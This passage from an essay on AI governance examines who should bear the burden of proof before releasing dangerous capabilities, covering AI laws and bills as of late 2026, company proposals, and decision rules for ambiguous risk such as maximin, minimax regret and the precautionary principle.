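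Being that strict would keep fewer safe capabilities from the public than it seems. If each of the ten independently and wrongly held back 60% of safe capabilities, all ten would hold back the same one only 0.6% of the time. The public would still get more than 99% of safe capabilities, though perhaps later.

These figures assume the holders make their mistakes independently. Laboratories that use the same tests tend to make the same mistakes, which brings the group's chance of error closer to that of a single holder. Competition raises the group's chance of error, because a company that fears losing customers has another reason to believe its model is safe.

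Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest several remedies, the simplest of which is for the holders to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Where they can't talk, each should consider that its decision matters only if the others have held back. Bidders in an auction reason similarly when they remember that the winner is often the person who overestimated the prize.

Suppose the holder of a capability initially thinks it is 50% likely to be dangerous. Its review wrongly clears 5% of dangerous capabilities and correctly clears 80% of safe ones. A clean result lowers the probability of danger to about 6%. If the holder then learns that another equally good reviewer judged the capability dangerous, the probability rises to 23%. With two such reviewers, it rises to 59%. The holder should be much less confident that the capability is safe than it would be from its own review alone,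 provided the others held back because of danger and not for commercial reasons.

The remaining remedy is to defer to a group or an institution. If ten holders vote, release requires six votes, and each holder has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous capability safe, the group would wrongly release it about three times in a million. Requiring unanimity would block too many safe releases. If each holder has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging a safe capability dangerous, there is an 89% chance that at least one vetoes it.

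A regulator also replaces ten decisions with one, but only for developers under its authority. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous for open release. A national law can correct this within one country, but developers elsewhere can still release a comparable model.

### What the law makes developers show

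By December 2026, most binding rules required developers to publish information about safety, not to prove that their models were safe.

| Law or proposal | What the developer must do | If it doesn't | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Publish a safety framework and test results; report incidents; in Illinois, also get an audit | Fines | All passed; California's in force since January |
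| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the risks of the most capable models | The European Commission can fine it or restrict the model | Commission's powers in force since August 2 |
| US testing order and White House accord | Nothing compulsory | No penalty | Voluntary |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Take part in federal evaluation | No deployment | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish a framework and reports; the largest companies also need outside verification | Fines; the government can stop an imminent catastrophe | Not enacted |

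California's law requires a company to publish a description of how it assesses catastrophic risk, which outsiders can then criticize. But Bullock notes that xAI complied with a framework that explained its practices only in general terms. The Illinois law adds a check by an outside auditor, but the company pays that auditor, and Bullock expects auditors to compete for customers by being undemanding.

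The European Union requires more. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations could pose a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm across the EU. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but has to substantiate the argument. Unless the Commission accepts it, the developer must test the model, reduce the risks and protect the weights, though it doesn't need a license before release. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission can demand changes, restrict or recall the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof at the start, but the Commission generally has to act to stop a release.

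The US government has relied on AI companies' cooperation. In May it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The June executive order set up a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test models' offensive cyber abilities before release.

In late September, six companies signed a further accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Under the existing terms,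 a company can still release a model without showing any evidence that it is safe.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed making withholding the default. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a Department of Energy evaluation program. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. Developers would comply by taking part and giving officials the information they asked for, which could include the model's weights. The bill sets no safety standard that a model must meet, so it imposes a burden of production but leaves the burden of persuasion to later legislation.

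### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill dated July 22, 2026, divides the burdens more carefully. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and get an annual audit. The other main duties would start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A company that large would have to hire a verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its precautions are adequate and report at least every six months.

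The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This is essentially the release threshold, except that it counts only catastrophic harm, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

The definition also accounts for marginal risk. A developer isn't responsible for the risk from information that people can already get in a similar form, unless the only other source is another AI model. This exception prevents developers from excusing a release by pointing to an earlier model that reveals the same information, but it could also make a developer answer for a danger that its model barely increases.

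Verifiers would have some reason to be strict, because they could lose their licenses if a model they approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had ignored them. But the developer chooses and pays its verifier, and doesn't need the verifier's approval before a release. It must report how it will respond to the verifier's advice, but apparently faces no fine just for rejecting it.

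To stop a release, the Commerce Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer could then request a hearing, where it would see the information behind the order, and the Secretary would "bear the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports the order". A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The order would also have to include the conditions for ending it, which the letter about Fable 5 did not include.

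The bill therefore mainly sets a publish default, with compulsory disclosure and emergency powers to intervene. It doesn't define "adequate evidence", and the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, would decide whether the Secretary had met the burden. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges until a final order. During those first weeks, the developer could lose access to its own model on a preliminary judgment, so the default would temporarily be to withhold.

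The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, which could displace much of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

Neither federal bill had become law by early December, and both will expire when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both houses. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) quotes one professor who expects President Trump to veto any AI regulation they pass, and another who thinks some Republicans may now support such regulation.

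### What the companies propose

On November 30 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published proposals for shared rules. Amodei presented five principles for legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release, internal use or training if the risk was unacceptable.
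3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
4. A speed limit would keep AI from improving itself without human involvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Stanton reports that Amodei wants a well-defined process for blocking models, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". His outline gives developers most of the burden of production but is less clear about the burden of persuasion. If the testers can't tell whether a risk is unacceptable, the government might have to allow the model because nobody has shown it is dangerous, or block it because nobody has shown it is safe.

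The speed limit could be a waiting period before a much more capable model helps to build its successors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for the law, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. A waiting period works like a disclosure deadline, since the company can use the model when the time is up without having to prove anything.

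Amodei also opposes broad limits on state laws and wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz quotes these passages and agrees with them. Liability ordinarily puts the burden of proof on the injured person, and only after the harm has occurred. It can discourage careless releases, but it is a poor substitute for review if the harm could exceed the company's assets.

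Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose something closer to affirmative safety in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

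They suggest perplexity as the measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who wasn't sure perplexity was the right measure but preferred it to computing power alone. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing, and a limit on computing would miss those gains.

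Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's own loss figures. He called loss an excellent research tool and wanted to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit: it misses much of what makes a model capable, laboratories could easily game it, and it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. Loss describes a model after pretraining, so it doesn't reflect what the model later gains from reinforcement learning.

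A laboratory could therefore stop pretraining just short of the limit and make the model far more capable by other means, without ever having to show its safeguards. Adding direct tests of ability would help close this gap, although those tests are becoming harder to build.

Even a perfect measure would only show when a laboratory has to produce its proof. Under Pachocki's plan, as Kaplan describes it, each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. If each laboratory also decides for itself when it has met that condition, the unilateralist's curse applies, and one laboratory's mistake is enough to let a dangerous model past the limit.

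## Deciding when the evidence stays ambiguous

A laboratory can run every test a regulator asks for and still be unable to defend a single probability of danger. Applying the release threshold means comparing one such probability with B / (B + H). When the evidence supports only a range, someone has to decide how to act on it, and people who agree about all the facts may disagree about that decision.

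### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg used a thought experiment to distinguish ambiguity from ordinary uncertainty. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player bets on the color of a ball drawn from the urn. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. But if the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", most people prefer "black or yellow".

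No single probability of black fits both answers. Someone who prefers red to black seems to think that fewer than a third of the balls are black. Someone who prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" seems to think that more than a third are black, since yellow wins either way. Both popular bets have known odds, one in three for red and two in three for "black or yellow".

A bet on red involves ordinary uncertainty, because the player doesn't know what will happen but knows how likely it is. A bet on black is ambiguous, because its chance of winning could be anything from zero to two thirds. The danger of a new pathogen study or AI model is usually more like the bet on black. Estimates of the risk from H5N1 laboratories, for example, differed by a factor of more than three million.

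A Bayesian would reply that the player should make a best guess about the black balls and stick to it. Someone deciding on a release could likewise average over the range of *p*, but the average depends on how they spread their belief across it. Suppose *p* lies between 0.1% and 10%. If every value is equally likely, the average is about 5%. If each doubling (such as 0.1% to 0.2%, or 1% to 2%) is equally likely, the average is about 2%. With a benefit of 1 and a harm of 30, the release threshold is about 3%, so the first assumption supports withholding and the second supports release, and the evidence doesn't favor either assumption.

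### Three rules for one capability

Other decision rules work from the range itself. Take a capability with a benefit of 1 and a probability of danger between 0.1% and 10%. Withholding is worth zero. Release is worth

1 − p(1 + H),

which is highest when *p* is 0.1% and lowest when it is 10%.

Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. In Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's 1989 version, the worst case is the lowest expected value under any probability in the range. A holder who follows this rule releases the capability only if release would be worthwhile at 10%, the least favorable probability in the range.

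Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise in which the holder gives some weight to the worst case and the rest to the best case, then releases the capability if the weighted average is above zero. Putting all the weight on the worst case gives maximin.

Under minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, the holder picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference in value between the option the holder picks and the best option given the true probability.

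| Harm | Release at 0.1% | Release at 10% | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.99 | +0.40 | Release | Release at any weight | Release |
| 15 | +0.98 | −0.60 | Withhold | Release if the worst case gets less than 62% | Release |
| 50 | +0.95 | −4.10 | Withhold | Release if the worst case gets less than 19% | Withhold |

With a harm of 5, release is worthwhile wherever *p* lies, so the default is irrelevant, and settling whether *p* is 1% or 9% would not change the decision. With a harm of 50, the possible loss from release is more than four times the possible gain, and withholding is the better choice under both maximin and minimax regret.

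The two rules give different answers when the harm is 15. Under maximin, the holder withholds because release could lose 0.60. Under minimax regret, the holder releases because that possible loss is smaller than the 0.98 that withholding would forgo if *p* were only 0.1%.

In a yes-or-no choice like this, applying each rule has the same effect as using one probability from the range. That probability is 10% for maximin and about 5%, the midpoint, for minimax regret. For the Hurwicz rule, it can be anywhere in the range, depending on the weight.

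### Defaults as attitudes to ambiguity

Each default also amounts to choosing a probability. If the publish default requires an objector to show that release would do more harm than good, an objector with only a range to work from must show that this holds even at 0.1%, so the default amounts to using the most optimistic estimate. If the withhold default requires the holder to show that release would do more good than harm, it amounts to using the most pessimistic estimate, as maximin does. Under either default, a less demanding standard of proof moves the decision toward the middle of the range, much as a different Hurwicz weight would.

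In this example, the two defaults lead to different decisions only if the harm is between 9 and 999. Release is better at every probability in the range if the harm is below 9, and withholding is better at every probability if it is above 999. This gap is wide because the highest value of *p* in the range is 100 times the lowest. If new evidence narrowed *p* to between 1% and 5%, the defaults would lead to different decisions only for harms between 19 and 99. With the original range, maximin and minimax regret lead to different decisions only for harms between 9 and about 19.

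All three rules have drawbacks. Maximin can make testing pointless. Suppose nobody can rule out any value of *p* up to 100%. In the worst case, the capability is certainly dangerous, and a policy of releasing it after a clean test causes a loss whenever the test misses the danger, while a policy of never releasing it loses nothing. Maximin therefore rules out release even after a clean test, unless the test never misses.

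Adding an option that nobody takes can change what minimax regret recommends. Suppose the holder of the capability with a harm of 15 could also withhold it and pay for defenses, which would lose 0.3 if *p* is 0.1% and gain 0.5 if *p* is 10%. The largest regrets are then 1.10 for release, 0.98 for simply withholding and 1.28 for withholding with defenses. The recommendation switches from release to simply withholding, although the payoffs of those two options haven't changed.

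Hurwicz's rule requires a weight for the best case against the worst, and nobody can say where that weight should come from. Case-by-case review of chip exports in effect lets each official choose a weight without stating it.

### Releasing to some people

A holder can sometimes release a capability to some people instead of everyone or no one. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, imagines a disease called x-pox that kills everyone who goes untreated. Doctors have two treatments and know that only one works, but not which one. Taking both is fatal. If everyone gets the same treatment, the whole community either lives or dies. If half get each, exactly half survive. He thinks a reasonable person could argue for either plan.

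For a choice between a familiar policy and an uncertain new one, minimax regret always favors a split if either could turn out better. When the familiar policy is worth zero, the share of people who should get the new one is

best-case gain / (best-case gain + worst-case loss).

With a harm of 15, the share is 0.984 / (0.984 + 0.6), so the holder should release the capability to about 62% of people. This reduces the largest possible regret to 0.37, from 0.60 for a full release. With a harm of 50, the share is about 19%, although the same rule withholds the capability if the only options are full release and no release.

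Manski notes that planners commonly put the burden of proof on a new policy, keeping the existing one unless there is considerable evidence that the new one is better. This gives more weight to wrongly adopting a policy than to wrongly rejecting it, and he sees no intrinsic reason for that imbalance. When a release can't be undone, the option value of waiting is a practical reason for it, but that reason doesn't apply to every innovation.

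The argument for splitting gets stronger if the planner can learn from the early results. In Manski's example, a school district considers a summer program for students about to enter high school. Without the program, students complete an average of 2.7 grades in four years. At first the district doesn't know the program's effect, so the average with the program could be anything from 0 to 4 grades. Each year's results narrow the range, and the district applies the formula again.

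| Years of results | Possible average with the program | Share of new students who get it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 32.5% |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 70% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 100% |

As a formula for staged release, this would put far more people in the early stages than a drug trial does, but it depends on a condition that many releases break. Manski's *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* assumes that treatment is "individualistic", which means that each person's treatment affects only that person. A student who attends the summer program, for example, doesn't change anyone else's grades. Manski's example of a policy that breaks the condition is limits on carbon emissions, because governments could set different limits for different companies but everybody shares one climate.

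A partial release reduces the harm only if the harm grows with the share of people who have access. Suppose instead that a single copy is enough to cause all of the harm, while the benefits still depend on how many people have the capability. With a harm of 15 and *p* at 10%, releasing to 62% of people would lose 0.94, while releasing to everyone would lose 0.60. Partial release is then the worst of the three choices, because it causes the same harm as full release but brings smaller benefits.

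Releasing model weights can easily violate the condition, because one recipient can copy the file for everybody. If each of 50 recipients has an independent 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. With 300 recipients, it is about 95%. Hosted access is closer to what Manski had in mind, at least for misuse such as fraud, which probably grows with the number of users. It helps less against a danger like a pandemic, where one user could harm everyone.

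The school district also learns from a random sample of its students, whereas AI developers usually pick their first partners because they trust them. A first stage without misuse is therefore weak evidence about what the public would do. Choosing partners by lottery would provide better evidence, but it would let in some untrustworthy people and exclude some hospitals. Manski points out that societies already accept lotteries for tax audits and jury service, where everyone has the same chance beforehand, but a hospital that lost a lottery for a defensive tool might not think an equal chance made up for going without it.

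### The precautionary principle

Environmental policy has a well-known version of the withhold default. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), signed by scientists, officials, lawyers and activists, calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, so the public doesn't have to show that the activity is harmful.

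The Rio Declaration of 1992 is milder than the Wingspread Statement. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. That lowers the standard of proof for people who want precautions but leaves the burden on them. The Wingspread Statement moved the burden to people who want to proceed, and it didn't limit this to cases of serious or irreversible damage.

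In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepts that regulators needn't wait for certainty and that even a low risk can justify action. He objects that the strong version of the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option creates some risk. A developer deciding whether to publish a model that finds software flaws can't prove that criminals won't use it if it's released, or that hospitals will be safe without it if it's withheld. Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind.

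The objection is stronger against the slogan than against the whole Wingspread statement, because the signers also wanted a review of every alternative, including taking no action. But they didn't explain how to choose when all the alternatives are risky, which two philosophers have since tried to do.

Stephen Gardiner's answer, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), was to use maximin only when nobody can have reliable probabilities, the people deciding care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could not accept. Mirror bacteria come close to meeting these conditions, because they promise fairly little and could be catastrophic. A model that finds software flaws doesn't meet them, because the gains matter a great deal and withholding it could also end badly. Gardiner's version avoids paralysis, but it no longer covers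 many of the cases in which people invoke the precautionary principle. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's single principle.

In 2014, Daniel Steel proposed a consistency test: if a version of the precautionary principle recommends a precaution, it must not also forbid that precaution. "Avoid anything that might cause serious harm" fails this test for the software model, because withholding the model might cause serious harm too. Suppose the rule is instead to avoid anything with at least a 1% chance of serious harm, and experts put the chance at 3% for publishing and 0.2% for withholding. The rule then forbids publishing and permits withholding. Steel would also choose the least burdensome precaution that passes, so if a filter on dangerous answers brought the risk of publishing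 below 1%, the developer should use the filter and release the model. Steel's approach is a good answer to Sunstein when the evidence can separate the two risks, but it doesn't help much if the estimates for both range from 0.1% to 10%.

One reason to give worst cases extra attention is that their probabilities are ambiguous. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends a different reason, which is that worse outcomes should count for more even when everyone knows the exact probabilities. These reasons can lead to different decisions once better evidence arrives. Suppose the harm is 15 and researchers establish that *p* is exactly 5%. Release then has a positive expected value, so someone who worried only about ambiguity should accept it. Someone who still objects is avoiding risk, and further research on *p* may not change their mind unless it proves that release is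 safe.

The writer Max More proposed a "proactionary principle" as the opposite of precaution. It treats the freedom to innovate as valuable in itself and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology. Under this principle, people should also count the opportunities they would lose to a restriction, and keep any restriction in proportion to the size and likelihood of the danger. Supporters argue that people learn mostly by trying things, so a rule that requires proof of safety first prevents them from getting that proof. This argument is strong for a small trial that someone can stop, but not for published weights. When nobody can narrow *p*, the decision under More's principle depends mostly on the burden of proof, which leads to the optimistic default of publishing.

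### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same difficulty when they write rules for AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than evidence about its risks appears. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

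Bengio and colleagues don't recommend how to decide when the evidence is ambiguous, but they explain why waiting may not make it clearer. Developers keep much of what they know private, and a model's test scores often don't predict how it behaves in use. In one study, researchers trained models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Bengio and colleagues also found no established way for anyone to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

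Some people would resolve the dilemma by requiring more evidence before governments act. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. The same year, 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argued that policymakers should hold the risks to "a high evidentiary standard" before pursuing "highly committal policy". This applies the publish default to regulation as well as to models, since developers can release until someone proves that a rule is necessary.

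Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the existing evidence is skewed, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are hard to measure. A technology can also look safe until it fails. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth. By the calculation for clean test runs, nine successes can't rule out a failure rate as high as 28%. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. That history is a reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show that a particular request for evidence is insincere.

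The two camps disagree less than their argument suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. They list 15 goals, including registering advanced models, getting outside risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025 they credited the United States with fully meeting only one, having a government institute for AI, though several states have since passed laws that cover others. Bommasani's group also favored a registry and incident reports, but didn't specify what regulators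 should do about them. Casper and Bommasani both helped write the *International AI Safety Report*.

In effect, process rules give developers a burden of production and leave the burden of persuasion for later. They also counter the incentive that developers have to avoid making records when they have no duty to keep them. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court.

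Casper and colleagues consider the burden of unnecessary registration paperwork negligible compared with the risks, which is probably right for a large company. Other process rules can restrict more than they appear to. If a developer needs an outside assessment before every release and no assessor is available, the rule effectively bans releases until one is. Casper and colleagues also answer the complaint that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. They argue that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information.

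Someone still has to judge the evidence the rules produce. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) would give a leading role to one of the field's main research conferences. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers there in 2023, so its participants would not be disinterested judges of the companies' models.

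How much a required test helps depends on its result. Suppose *p* lies between 0.1% and 10%, and a regulator requires a test that detects 90% of dangerous capabilities and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe ones. A clean result lowers the range to between 0.01% and 1.2%. Release is then the better choice across the whole range, whether the harm is 15 or 50, and both defaults should allow it. If its error rates are known, the test would give a clean result at least 82% of the time. An alarm would widen the range to between 0.9% and 50%, and the decision would again depend on the default.
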